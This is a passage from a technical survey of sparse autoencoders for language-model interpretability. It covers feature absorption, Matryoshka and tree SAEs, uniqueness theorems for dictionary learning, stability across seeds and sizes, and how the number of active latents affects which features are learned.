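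The researchers first produced this effect in artificial data with four perpendicular features and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. They then made the second feature occur only when the first was also present, much as the word "short" occurs only where there is a word starting with S. The SAE learned one latent that fired on the first feature only when the second was absent, and another whose direction combined both features.

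Absorption reduces the number of active latents, as a compound latent for colour and shape does, but it doesn't need a larger dictionary. The SAE already has a latent for "short", so it can tilt that latent's direction towards "starts with S" and switch off the broader "starts with S" latent. *C2R* (Jin, Wang et al., 2026) proves that the usual sparsity rules favour this arrangement when reconstruction is equally good. If the two features have strengths s and t, separate latents add s + t to an L1 penalty, while one combined latent adds √(s² + t²), which is less. Under TopK, the combined latent counts as one active latent instead of two.

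In the artificial example, too, an SAE has exactly as many latents as there are features and still learns the wrong ones. Comparing directions would not reveal the problem, because the broad latent has exactly the right direction but fails to fire on some inputs where it should. The narrow latent has a similarity of 0.71 to the broad feature, so the rule that Leask and colleagues used for GPT-2 would count it as a variant of an old latent, although it also represents a new feature.

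Chanin and colleagues used a spelling task to look for absorption in real models. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts that asked for the first letter of a word, and recorded the model's activations at that word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the activations whether the word starts with that letter. They compared the probe's performance with that of the SAE latents most closely aligned with it.

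One Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents had a latent that fired on most words starting with S but not on "short". A latent for the word "short" fired instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as well aligned with a probe for "starts with S" as the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction. Turning it off greatly weakened the model's preference for the correct letter, but had no significant effect once the part of its direction that matched the probe was removed. So the model was using the first-letter information in the "short" latent to identify the letter.

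To measure how often absorption happened, they counted the words that the probe classified correctly but the first-letter latents didn't fire on, and where one other latent, aligned with the probe, had by far the largest effect on the answer. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including those for Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. The measure probably underestimates absorption, because it leaves out cases where several latents absorb the feature together or the first-letter latent still fires weakly. It also can't be used on layers after the 17th in Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved the first-letter information away from the word.

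Absorption was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. A larger dictionary has more narrow latents that can take over from a broad one, and a tighter limit on active latents increases the benefit of doing so. When the limit was relaxed, first-letter latents missed fewer words but fired more often on words starting with other letters. No SAE matched the probe, and the best sparsity varied between layers and letters, so no single size or sparsity solved the problem in every case. The Gemma Scope SAEs in this study had only two sizes, about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, so the results can't show whether broad latents recover in much larger dictionaries.

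Not all splitting damages latents in this way. Another Gemma Scope SAE had one latent for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a lowercase l, and together they covered the letter well. These could reasonably count as one feature or two, depending on whether case matters to the person counting.

### Training several sizes at once

Bussmann and colleagues tried to keep broad and narrow latents in the same dictionary. They introduced Matryoshka SAEs, which contain several nested dictionaries. In their main experiment, on Gemma 2 2B, the smallest dictionary was the first 2,048 latents, and the larger ones were the first 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and all 65,536. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors of all five.

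The first 2,048 latents therefore have to reconstruct activations on their own. If a broad latent in this group stopped firing on "short", and the latent for "short" was in a later group, the smallest dictionary would reconstruct "short" less accurately. Training therefore penalizes absorption, at least when the broad and narrow latents are in different groups. This explanation is plausible, but *HiPACE* (2026) points out that the argument that the smallest dictionary learns the broad feature needs an extra assumption about the data or the training.

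The researchers compared the result with a BatchTopK SAE, a version of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents across a batch instead of the number on each input. With an average of 40 active latents:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed to detect a first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

In a separate comparison, meta-SAEs explained 55% of the variance in the latent directions of a standard dictionary with 36,864 latents, but only 42% for a Matryoshka dictionary of the same size. The Matryoshka latents therefore shared less structure with one another. On a chess-playing model, where the board provides known features to look for, Matryoshka SAEs showed no clear advantage over other SAEs. Training them on Gemma also took about 50% longer.

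Matryoshka training lets a researcher use a large dictionary without losing as many broad latents, which makes the choice of size less risky. But the researcher still has to choose the largest size, and now the smaller ones too. When Bussmann and colleagues used three nested dictionaries instead of five, the language model made better predictions from the reconstructions, but absorption increased. With ten, absorption fell slightly, but the predictions got worse and the latents were less interpretable. Drawing the smaller sizes at random during training worked about as well as fixing them, so there is no sign here that particular sizes match levels in the model.

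Broad latents that survive in a Matryoshka SAE are also weaker evidence of stability than those that survive in separately trained dictionaries, because the Matryoshka loss keeps the early latents useful on their own whatever the largest size is. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the method doesn't guarantee the same latents in another training run or at another level of sparsity.

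Two methods from 2026 are meant to avoid the loss in reconstruction. In one, Jin and colleagues added a penalty that discourages latents with similar directions from dividing one feature between them across a batch of inputs. On Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents, this reduced splitting and absorption compared with BatchTopK without making reconstruction worse. Matryoshka SAEs still had less of both, but reconstructed the activations less accurately. The penalty is based on the assumption that latents with similar directions are usually redundant. If Bricken and colleagues are right that genuine features cluster together, the penalty could merge features that the model keeps separate. Jin and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk.

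*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) assigns narrow latents to broader parents and lets a narrow latent fire only when its parent does. On GPT-2 small, its SAEs had about as little absorption and splitting as Matryoshka SAEs and reconstructed activations better, but had many more dead latents. Training can move a dead latent to a different parent, but the researchers choose in advance how many levels the tree has and how many latents each level gets.

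## When does mathematics guarantee a single correct dictionary?

Under strict conditions, only one sparse dictionary can rebuild a set of activations exactly, and its size is a natural number of features. Older theorems assume that the dictionary's size and sparsity are known in advance. A 2026 theorem lets both vary, which makes it more relevant to SAEs. But language models break several of its conditions, and it applies only to exact reconstructions, which no SAE achieves.

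### What data can determine

A dictionary is identifiable if any other dictionary that reconstructs the same activations equally sparsely has the same latents, apart from their order and scale. Order and scale are always free, because renumbering the latents changes nothing, and neither does doubling the length of a latent's direction while halving the latent's values.

Sparsity makes a single correct dictionary possible. On the flat disc described earlier, rotated axes worked as well as the originals. If the points lay only along the two original axes, those axes would need one active latent to rebuild each point, while axes rotated by 45 degrees would need two.

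The dictionary must also meet the *spark condition*, which requires that different codes with at most k active latents produce different activations. Equivalently, no direction in any group of 2k can be a weighted sum of the others. The six-latent dictionary from the first section fails because its latents for French text and computer code point in opposite directions, so activating both equally gives the same vector as activating neither. If the activations have at least 2k dimensions, almost every random choice of directions meets the condition.

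### Theorems for a known size and sparsity

Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries*, proved that noiseless data determine a single dictionary under several conditions. The dictionary must meet the spark condition, every input must have exactly k active latents, and every combination of k latents must occur in at least k + 1 inputs. Inputs with the same combination must span all k of its dimensions, and inputs with different combinations must not happen to lie in one k-dimensional subspace. Any competing dictionary and its codes must also meet these conditions. Cohen and Gillis (2018), in *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning*, object that ruling out such coincidences among inputs comes close to assuming uniqueness from the start.

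Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, removed every condition on the competing dictionary except that it have m latents, with at most k active on each input. Suppose there are six latents, two are active at a time, and each of the 15 possible pairs occurs in 30 inputs. A competing dictionary also has only 15 pairs, so at least two of the 30 inputs from any original pair must use the same competing pair. If those two inputs point in different directions, they fix a plane, and both pairs must span it. The plane of latents 1 and 2 meets the plane of latents 1 and 3 in a single line, the direction of latent 1, so the competing dictionary must also have a latent along that line.

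Real data are noisy, and researchers don't know the right dictionary size. In *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) partly addressed both problems. They proved that if the reconstruction error on every input is small enough, a dictionary with k active latents per input needs at least m latents. If it has exactly m, its directions differ from the true ones by at most a constant times the error.

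A dictionary that is slightly too large still contains some of the true directions. Suppose there are a million features, 32 are active at a time, and the data contain a million overlapping combinations arranged so that each feature belongs to 32 of them. Each extra latent then lowers the guaranteed number of true directions by 31. A dictionary with 10,000 latents too many still contains at least 690,000 of them, but none are guaranteed once the excess passes about 3%. The guarantee has to end at some size, because a dictionary with one latent for each input would reconstruct everything.

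The theorems also ask for a great deal of data:

| Theorem | Inputs that suffice, 6 latents with 2 active | Inputs that suffice, 1 million latents with 32 active |
|---|---|---|
| Aharon and colleagues | 45 | About 10^158 |
| Hillar and Sommer | 450 | About 5 × 10^314 |
| Garfinkle and Hillar | 96 | About 10^164 |

For comparison, the largest GPT-4 dictionary was trained on 40 billion (4 × 10^10) tokens. The numbers in the table are sufficient, but much less data may be enough. Hillar and Sommer showed that if the inputs are drawn randomly, the 45 in the first row would be enough without any conditions on the competitor. In simulations of small cases, Garfinkle and Hillar found that the probability of success approached one with a small fraction of the inputs their theorem requires.

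Whether the dictionary is unique depends on how the inputs are distributed as well as how many there are. Cohen and Gillis constructed nine inputs in three dimensions, three for each pair of directions, and showed that two different dictionaries of three latents can both reconstruct them exactly. This disproved an earlier published theorem. If the nine inputs are instead split four, three and two among the pairs, the dictionary is unique, provided that no two inputs from the same pair are parallel and the inputs avoid a few other coincidences. Randomly generated data would almost never be ambiguous in this way, but a theorem that covers all data has to exclude such cases.

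### When size and sparsity can vary

A researcher training an SAE doesn't know how many features there are or how many are active at once. Peng and colleagues therefore compare dictionaries of different sizes and sparsities. They assume that each activation is an exact sum of at most K of M atomic features, with non-negative strengths.

They also assume that the directions are well separated, in a sense called the *lower restricted isometry property*. For some fixed γ above zero, every code v with at most 2K active latents must satisfy:

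length of Av ≥ γ × length of v

where A is the matrix of directions. This is a stricter form of the spark condition, because different codes must not only give different activations but give activations that are some distance apart. For two directions of length one with cosine similarity c, the largest possible γ is √(1 − c) when c is positive. It is 1 for perpendicular directions, 0.71 for a similarity of 0.5 and only 0.14 for a similarity of 0.98.

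The last assumption is *richness*. Every combination of K features must occur, and its strengths must vary so freely that no finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces contains them all. Theorem 1 then compares the atomic dictionary with any other well-separated dictionary that rebuilds every activation exactly:

| Competing dictionary | Result |
|---|---|
| Fewer than K active latents, any finite size | Impossible |
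| M latents, K active | Identical to the atomic dictionary, apart from order |
| Fewer than M latents | Needs at least 2K active |

M is therefore the smallest dictionary size at which the error can reach zero with K active latents, and at that size the dictionary's contents are uniquely determined. Data like this would pass both the saturation test and the stability test. The theorem doesn't guarantee that larger dictionaries are unique, because a researcher could always add latents that never fire.

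The factor of two can't be improved in general. Suppose three features lie in a plane at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, with one active at a time, so M is 3 and K is 1. Two latents, at 0 and 90 degrees, can reconstruct every input, but both must be active whenever the 45-degree feature occurs.

For typical directions in many dimensions, a smaller dictionary can need many more active latents. Peng and colleagues prove that for almost every choice of M directions in d dimensions, an exact dictionary of M′ latents, where M′ is greater than d, needs at least 1 + (d − 1)(M − M′)/M active latents. With d = 3,072, the size of one of the embeddings they studied, a dictionary 10% smaller than M would need at least 309 active latents.

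### Why the strengths must vary

Richness rules out compound latents like those in the colour and shape example, where each of the 100 combinations could have its own latent only because every feature had a fixed strength.

If the strengths can vary, red at strength 1 with square at strength 2 points in a different direction from red at strength 2 with square at strength 1, so a single latent can't rebuild both. If each strength can be 1, 2 or 3, there are seven possible ratios, so covering red squares exactly takes seven compounds. With ten levels it takes 63, and with freely varying strengths no finite number is enough.

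This argument requires exact reconstruction. Nine compounds spread evenly between "red" and "square" would put every mixture within 5 degrees of a latent, leaving a squared error of less than 1%. A dictionary of 900 such compounds would rebuild any mixture of one colour and one shape almost perfectly with one active latent. Covering mixtures of varying strengths takes more compounds, but an SAE can still use them when reconstruction only has to be approximate.

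### How the proof works

The proof begins with the space spanned by any K atomic features. Every activation in that space must also be a sum of a few latents from the competing dictionary. There are only finitely many groups of those latents, and richness ensures that the activations don't fit into finitely many smaller subspaces. A single group must therefore span the whole space, which takes at least K latents. If the competing dictionary also has M latents with K active, its spans match those of the atomic features one to one, and intersecting them recovers the individual directions, as in Hillar and Sommer's proof.

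The harder case is a competitor with fewer than M latents. Each atomic direction is a sum of some of the competitor's latents, so we can list the latents that make up each feature. If the competitor needs fewer than 2K active latents, then the lists for any group of up to K features together contain fewer than 2K latents, because a single group of active latents covers them all. But the lists for any group of up to 2K features together contain at least as many latents as there are features in the group, because the features' directions are independent.

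Peng and colleagues show that these two facts make it possible to assign every feature its own latent. If it weren't possible, there would be a smallest group of features with too few latents on their lists to give each feature its own. That group would have more than 2K features, and 2K + 1 of them could be connected in a tree by 2K links, each representing a different latent that is on the lists of both features it connects. The features in a tree can be split into two sides so that every link joins a feature on one side to a feature on the other. The smaller side would have at most K features, but their lists would contain all 2K latents, which contradicts the first fact. Every feature therefore gets its own latent, so the competitor has at least M latents.

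### Do language models meet the conditions?

For Theorem 1 to apply, activations would have to be exact sums of the atomic features. With 16 million latents and k = 32, the formula for GPT-4 gives a normalised error of about 0.30. If an input had 32 equally strong, perpendicular features, leaving out nine or ten of them would produce an error about that large. So neither Theorem 1 nor a guarantee for small errors applies to the SAE. The activations could still be exact sums, because the SAE may be too small or have the wrong k. Peng and colleagues have a separate theorem for approximate dictionaries that are too small.

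K is the largest number of features active on any input. If most inputs had 20 active features and a few had 200, K would be 200, and every combination of 200 features would have to occur. No exact dictionary could then use k = 32, whatever its size.

The requirement that every combination occur can't hold literally. There are about 10^156 ways to choose 32 features from a million, and many make no sense, since a token can't be both "the" and "of". Any model with a maximum input length also has finitely many possible inputs, so its activations fit into finitely many lines and richness fails whenever K is above 1. Richness can still be a useful idealisation if the inputs are far more varied than any practical dictionary could store individually, but the theorem doesn't establish how much variety is enough.

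Curved features can violate the separation condition. Suppose a feature's values form a circle centred on zero. If strengths cannot be negative, reaching every point on the circle takes at least three directions. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, which violates the condition if K is 2 or more. Peng and colleagues suggest that correlations between ordinary atomic features could produce the manifolds that researchers have observed. Curved features would then be compatible with sums of atomic features, but strong correlations would also mean that many combinations never occur.

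Ordinary SAE training doesn't enforce the separation condition either. A dictionary with latents for two features and a third for their compound violates it when k is at least 2, because the third is a weighted sum of the other two.

### Parents and children

The atomic directions stop being unique when one feature occurs only together with another. Suppose a child feature with direction a₂ and strength z₂ is active only when its parent, with direction a₁ and strength z₁, is active too. Then for any number λ:

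z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ = (z₁ + λz₂)a₁ + z₂(a₂ − λa₁)

The right-hand side subtracts some of the parent's direction from the child's and raises the parent's value to compensate. For example, the parent could be "starts with S", with strength 2, and the child "short", with strength 1 and a perpendicular direction. Setting λ = 1 raises the parent latent's value to 3 and changes the child latent's direction to a₂ − a₁, but the total is still 2a₁ + a₂. When the child is absent, the parent latent's value stays the same.

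Each positive λ gives a different dictionary with the same size, sparsity and reconstructions, so these properties don't fully determine the directions. The new child direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with the original when λ is 1, and 0.45 when λ is 2. Each latent still fires on exactly the same inputs as before, because z₁ + λz₂ is positive whenever the parent is present. A researcher who compared directions could nevertheless conclude that the two dictionaries had learned different features.

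Negative values of λ can also destroy the activation patterns. If the parent and child both have strength 1 and λ is −1, the parent latent's value falls to zero whenever the child is present, and the child latent points along a₁ + a₂. Peng and colleagues avoid this outcome, known as feature absorption, by letting the child be much stronger than the parent on some inputs. Any negative λ would then make the parent latent's value negative on those inputs, which their dictionaries don't allow. The patterns therefore survive only if the child's strength varies enough relative to the parent's, and whether it does in language models is an empirical question.

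Comparing directions can also make different features look the same. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, construct features whose directions all share one large component. Any two directions can have a cosine similarity of about 0.9, yet a separate linear probe can read each feature accurately by ignoring the shared component. A rule that matches latents at a similarity of 0.7 would treat all these features as one.

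### How many features would fit?

Theorems can limit how many features a model could store, even if they can't establish how many it has. Garg and colleagues suppose that at most k of m features are active, each with a strength between −1 and 1, and ask how many dimensions d are needed for linear probes to read every feature to within an error ε.

Each active feature adds error to the readings of the others in proportion to the overlap between their directions. If no overlap exceeds ε/k, the total error from k active features is at most ε. Random directions for m features have overlaps this small if the dimension d is roughly 4k² ln(m)/ε², so the number of features that fit grows exponentially with d. Garg and colleagues also prove that d must be at least proportional to (k²/log k) × log(m/k), so choosing the directions more carefully can't reduce d by much.

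The number of features guaranteed to fit depends heavily on the assumptions. With an error of 0.5, 4,096 dimensions and four active features, a calculation using random directions guarantees room for about 9 million features. With eight active features, it guarantees room for only 55, even though 4,096 perpendicular directions would fit. With four active features and 8,192 dimensions, it guarantees room for about 80 trillion. The proof that no arrangement does much better leaves a constant unspecified, so it doesn't give a numerical maximum for any particular model.

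The limit also depends on how the features are read. A non-linear decoder that searches for the sparsest code needs only on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions, so many more features can fit. Adding a threshold to each linear probe, as an SAE encoder does, barely changes the limit. Shi and colleagues distinguish seven quantities that researchers call capacity, each measuring a different resource.

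Even if we knew the exact maximum, we would not know how many features a model has learned. Training does not change a model's number of dimensions, so a model with random weights has the same limit as the trained one. The toy network of Elhage and colleagues also stored different numbers of features in the same two dimensions.

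## Do larger dictionaries keep the features that smaller ones found?

Larger dictionaries keep many of the features that smaller ones found, but not all. In tests on two text-embedding models, about 70% of the latents in a dictionary of 4,096 latents had a close match in every larger dictionary, up to a size of 131,072. This is the weaker form of stability, in which old latents persist while new ones keep appearing. However, two dictionaries of the same size can differ considerably even when trained on the same data, and agreement between dictionaries doesn't always mean that their latents are right.

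### Same data, different seeds

Training starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. If there were one correct dictionary and training always found it, every seed would lead to the same dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK SAEs with different seeds on one layer of the small language model Pythia 160M. Each SAE had 32,768 latents, and both processed the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

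The order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so the researchers used an algorithm that pairs them one to one to maximize total similarity. They ran it separately on the encoder and decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. They found that 42% of the latents were shared. When they trained nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in any one still had no match in the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents had clear meanings, so a single run misses interpretable latents that another run would find.

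Among SAEs with 131,072 latents trained on Llama 3 8B with different random seeds, 30% of latents were shared. On Pythia, the share fell as either the number of latents (n) or the number active per token (k) increased, and rose with longer training. Paulo and Belrose concluded that SAEs seem to diverge as they get larger.

The number of stable latents can still rise when their share of the dictionary falls. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained many TopK SAEs on the residual streams of GPT-2, Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, at three layers of each. They called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other runs contained a latent with a similar decoder direction, and unstable if at most 5% did. When n increased from 16,384 to 65,536, the stable share fell at seven of the nine layers, but the number of stable latents rose at all nine, by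 a factor of 2.5 to 6. At the worst layer, the unstable share rose from 6% to 47%, while the number of stable latents grew from about 8,400 to 20,700.

### Why separate runs disagree

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) proves that two runs will converge on the same latents if they have the same objective and enough data, training gets close to the best solution, and all the best solutions contain the same latents. Two runs could disagree because any one of these conditions fails.

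Some of the difference between dictionaries comes from too little training data. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. Only 2% of the latents had a strict match in the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. Reconstruction was close to the reference in both cases, so good reconstruction doesn't show that the latents have stopped changing.

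More training data doesn't remove all the disagreement between runs. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased training on GPT-2 from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8%. These latents fired less often than the stable ones and contributed much less to the reconstruction. Many responded to word fragments, such as "Tro" at the start of a word. Their individual directions rarely recurred in other runs, but together they occupied much the same lower-dimensional region in every run.

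The researchers reproduced this pattern in artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions. They gave 80 features unrestricted directions and confined the other 20 to a single plane. SAEs found the 80 in almost every run, but a latent for one of the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. As with the flat disc in the first section, the plane was fixed but the SAEs could divide it into different directions. But the plane contained exactly 20 features, so unstable latents don't prove that a model lacks a definite number of features. Placing 20 features in one plane also breaks the separation condition in the uniqueness theorems.

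The share of stable latents also depends on the sparsity rule. With about 62 latents active, an SAE with an L1 penalty had 81% stable latents and almost no unstable ones, but explained only 83% of the variance. A TopK SAE with 64 active latents explained 89% of the variance, with 52% of its latents stable and 10% unstable. This helps explain why Leask and colleagues found such high agreement between SAEs with an L1 penalty.

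Agreement between dictionaries depends on what the language model has learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the dictionary training on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable share of latents fell sharply, although many latents still passed an automated interpretability test.

### The recovery principle

If atomic features exist, dictionaries that are too small to hold them all should still agree on the common ones. Peng and colleagues prove a version of this, which they call the recovery principle. Let p_i be the share of inputs that contain the i-th most common atomic feature, and let T(n) be the sum of these shares for every feature after the n-th. A good dictionary of n latents recovers feature i whenever:

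p_i ≥ C × T(n)

Here C is a constant that doesn't depend on n or on the total number of features, M. A dictionary recovers a feature if one of its latents points in nearly the same direction as the feature and fires on nearly the same inputs.

The theorem assumes that exactly K features are active on every input and that the dictionary uses at most K latents to represent it. For any two features, each must sometimes occur without the other, and the strengths of active features must vary freely. The dictionary's error must be within a fixed multiple of the lowest achievable, and its latents must be well separated.

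The proof starts from the fact that a dictionary of the n most common features would have an error at most proportional to T(n). A good dictionary can't have a much larger error, so it must rebuild common combinations of features well. To rebuild every mixture of K given features accurately, it needs a group of K latents that spans almost the same space as those features. Intersecting these groups then isolates individual directions, as in the uniqueness proofs.

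T(n) shrinks as the dictionary size n grows, so features guaranteed at one size are also guaranteed at larger sizes, and the list slowly gets longer. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as i^(−(1+a)), T(n) falls as n^(−a), and the number of guaranteed features grows as n^(a/(1+a)). For 131,072 latents, ignoring constant factors, that is about 50 features if a = 0.5 and about five if a = 0.163.

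The constants weaken the guarantee much further. With only two features active at a time, the proof gives a C above 10^19, so with frequencies like these the theorem guarantees nothing at any practical size. It is useful mainly for predicting which features should persist and why.

Larger trained SAEs kept far more of the latents that smaller ones found in simulations with 4,096 features, eight of them active at a time. With k = 8 and feature frequencies that fell roughly as i^(−1.6), about 95% of the latents in each dictionary had a match in every larger one, based on when the latents fired.

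### Three tests on text embeddings

Peng and colleagues tested three predictions on Google's gemini-embedding-2 and NVIDIA's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, whose embeddings have 3,072 and 4,096 dimensions. They trained TopK SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents, on about 90 million texts. They raised k with dictionary size, from 32 in the smaller ones to 64 and then 128 in the largest.

The first prediction was that many latents in a small dictionary would have matches in all the larger ones. The researchers paired the latents one to one and required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 between decoder directions:

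| Latents in smaller dictionary | Larger dictionaries | Matched in all of them, Gemini | Matched in all of them, Nemotron | Matched in a second run of the same size, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 8 | 59% | 51% | 92% |
| 4,096 | 5 | 73% | 69% | 87% |
| 32,768 | 2 | 48% | 39% | 54% |

At 32,768 latents, almost as many latents disappeared when only the seed changed as when the dictionary grew, so most of the apparent effect of size there may be ordinary differences between runs. At 512 latents, size made a much bigger difference. Latents that fired more often were also more likely to persist, as the theory predicts.

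To test the second prediction, that dictionaries trained on different data would share latents, the researchers trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five mixtures of texts. Two mixtures came from separating the Wikipedia-based datasets from the rest, two came from dividing the datasets at random, and the fifth contained everything. Between 26% and 59% of the latents matched across pairs of mixtures, whereas at most 15% of principal components did, and usually almost none. Principal components are a weak baseline, because those with similar variance can rotate freely when the data change slightly. Some of the mixtures also shared datasets.

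The third prediction was that large dictionaries would recover both broad and narrow features. The researchers tested this on three labeled hierarchies, which were the first one or two letters of words, the continents and countries of cities, and the biological classification of species. For each category, they picked the latent and threshold that best identified it on half the data, then scored that choice on the other half. At every level of all three hierarchies, average scores were highest for dictionaries with 65,536 or 131,072 latents. The largest Gemini dictionary also had both broad and narrow latents for food, including one for food in general, one for potatoes and one for hash browns.

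### Pets, dogs and cats

Feature splitting and absorption suggest that broad latents should disappear as a dictionary grows. Peng and colleagues use a small example to show how they could disappear and then return. Suppose there are three perpendicular features, "pet", "cat" and "dog", each of strength 1. Half the inputs are about cats and contain "pet" and "cat", and the other half are about dogs and contain "pet" and "dog". The best directions depend on how many latents the dictionary has for these features:

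| Latents | Directions | Active on a cat input | Active on a dog input | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two parts pet, one part cat, one part dog | The only latent | The only latent | 0.5 |
| 2 | Pet plus cat; pet plus dog | Pet plus cat | Pet plus dog | 0 |
| 3 | Pet; cat; dog | Pet and cat | Pet and dog | 0 |

If the dictionary has one latent, that latent fires on every pet. If it has two, neither fires on both cats and dogs, although both contain some of the "pet" direction. With three, the dictionary can again have a separate latent for pets.

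The third latent doesn't reduce the error in this example, because two latents already rebuild every input exactly. Separating the features reduces the error only if k is at least 2 and the features' strengths vary, so that some inputs contain a lot of "pet" and only a little "cat". With k = 1, separate latents for "pet", "cat" and "dog" would leave an error of 1 on every input, so the compounds would be much better however many latents were available.

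The latents for words starting with "a" followed the same course in the Gemini dictionaries. For each dictionary, the table gives the share of words with four different beginnings that made its main "a" latent fire:

| Dictionary | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 latents, k = 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 latents, k = 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 latents, k = 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

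The dictionary with 2,048 latents had separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as", each of which also contained some of the "a" direction. In the largest dictionary, the broad latent worked again.

The example also shows a weakness in the first test. The single pet latent has a cosine similarity of 0.87 with "pet plus cat" and 0.82 with "pet". With a threshold of 0.7, the test would therefore count it as persisting at every dictionary size, even though the middle dictionary has no latent that fires on all pets. With more species, all equally common, the similarity to each compound is lower but stays above 0.7.

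Comparing when latents fire is a better check than comparing their directions. If pets are rare and there are three equally common species, the broad pet latent's activity correlates at only about 0.58 with that of a latent for one species. With two species, the correlation can still reach 0.7. Peng and colleagues also ran this check, requiring a correlation of at least 0.7, and found that 60% of the Gemini latents and 66% of the Nemotron latents persisted at size 4,096. Most of the persistence therefore reflects similar firing as well as similar directions.

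### More latents, or more active latents?

The broad "a" latent returned in a dictionary that had both more latents and a higher k. To separate the two effects, Peng and colleagues retrained some of the smaller dictionaries with k = 128. The dip and recovery disappeared, which suggests that the broad latents had been lost mainly because k was too low. This weakens the evidence that broad latents return because the dictionary gets larger.

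Raising k to 128 in the smaller dictionary also lowered the share of latents that persisted at size 4,096, from 73% to 59% for Gemini and from 69% to 64% for Nemotron. The researchers kept the original larger dictionaries, some of which had k = 64. Only the comparison starting from 32,768 latents used k = 128 throughout, where 39% of latents persisted for Gemini and 42% for Nemotron.

Jin and colleagues blame the sparsity rules for the loss of broad latents, so they change the training objective instead of enlarging the dictionary. The disagreement may depend partly on which sparsity rule is used. Under an L1 penalty, folding a broad feature into narrower latents lowers the penalty at any dictionary size. Under TopK, folding frees an active latent, which helps only if the SAE has something else to represent with it. A high enough k should therefore weaken the incentive to fold, as the experiment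 with k = 128 suggests.

The comparison with atomic features is also indirect, because Peng and colleagues used latents from their largest dictionary as stand-ins for atomic features when they broke down the latents of smaller ones. For example, one latent in the 4,096-latent dictionary fired on mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, while the largest dictionary had a separate latent for each. But the largest dictionary's latents could also be compounds that a still larger dictionary would break up.

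Unlike text embeddings, a language model's internal layers also contain the information the model uses to predict the next token. Peng and colleagues name residual streams as a natural next place to test the theory. Gerasimov and colleagues' results on residual streams fit a growing set of reproducible latents, but they compared runs of the same size, so their results don't show whether a small dictionary's latents survive in a larger one. Leask and colleagues compared different sizes in their stitching experiments, but they asked how much of the larger dictionary was new.

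None of the three tests shows how many atomic features there are in total. In the Gemini dictionaries, the number of latents that matched in a second run rose from 470 at size 512 to 3,564 at 4,096 and 17,856 at 32,768. The growth slowed from about 7.6 times to 5 times per eightfold increase in size. The dictionaries could be starting to run out of features, but rare features are also harder to learn reliably, which would slow growth even if the number of features were unlimited.

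### When k is wrong

The recovery principle assumes that the dictionary uses as many active latents as there are active features. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) examined what happens when these numbers differ, using artificial data built from 50 perpendicular features. On average, about 11 features were active per input. Some pairs of features tended to occur together and others tended not to.

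An SAE with k = 11 learned the correct features. One trained with k = 5 learned latents that mixed several features, but its squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary with the correct directions and the same limit of five active latents. At k = 5, training for reconstruction therefore leads away from the correct dictionary.

This happens because a latent can partly make up for others that can't fire. If two features often occur together but only one latent can be active, tilting that latent towards the missing feature lowers the average error. If two features tend not to occur together, the latent for one picks up a negative amount of the other. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when k is too low, the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the error, so training will move an SAE away from it even if it starts there.

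Setting k too high also caused mixing, but many latents remained correct and the error was easier to undo. The SAE learned the correct features when k started at 20 and was gradually lowered to 11, but many latents stayed wrong when k started at 2 and was raised to 11.

This complicates the stability test. Paulo and Belrose found that separate runs agree more when k is lower, and so did Gerasimov and colleagues. On GPT-2, reducing k from 80 to 32 raised the stable share from 50% to 62%. If a low k makes mixed latents the best solution, several runs can agree because they all learn the same mixtures, just as they can agree on the same compounds.

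### Finding k without knowing n

In real models nobody knows how many features are active, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of mixing in the dictionary. Because latents that contain parts of the same features should point in more similar directions, the researchers averaged the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of latents. In the artificial data, this average was lowest at the correct k of 11.

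They then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In both models, the average similarity rose sharply once k fell below about 200. Classifiers that used only a few latents to detect a concept also worked best when k was around 200. At one Gemma layer, however, the similarity barely changed over a wide range of higher k values. The measure is therefore better for ruling out a k that is too low than for picking an exact value.

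The best k also depends on the dictionary size, because a dictionary that lacks the rarer features doesn't need active latents for them. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 25 latents on the data with 50 features, the similarity was lowest at a k of about 7.6, which is the average number of the 25 most common features that are active at once.

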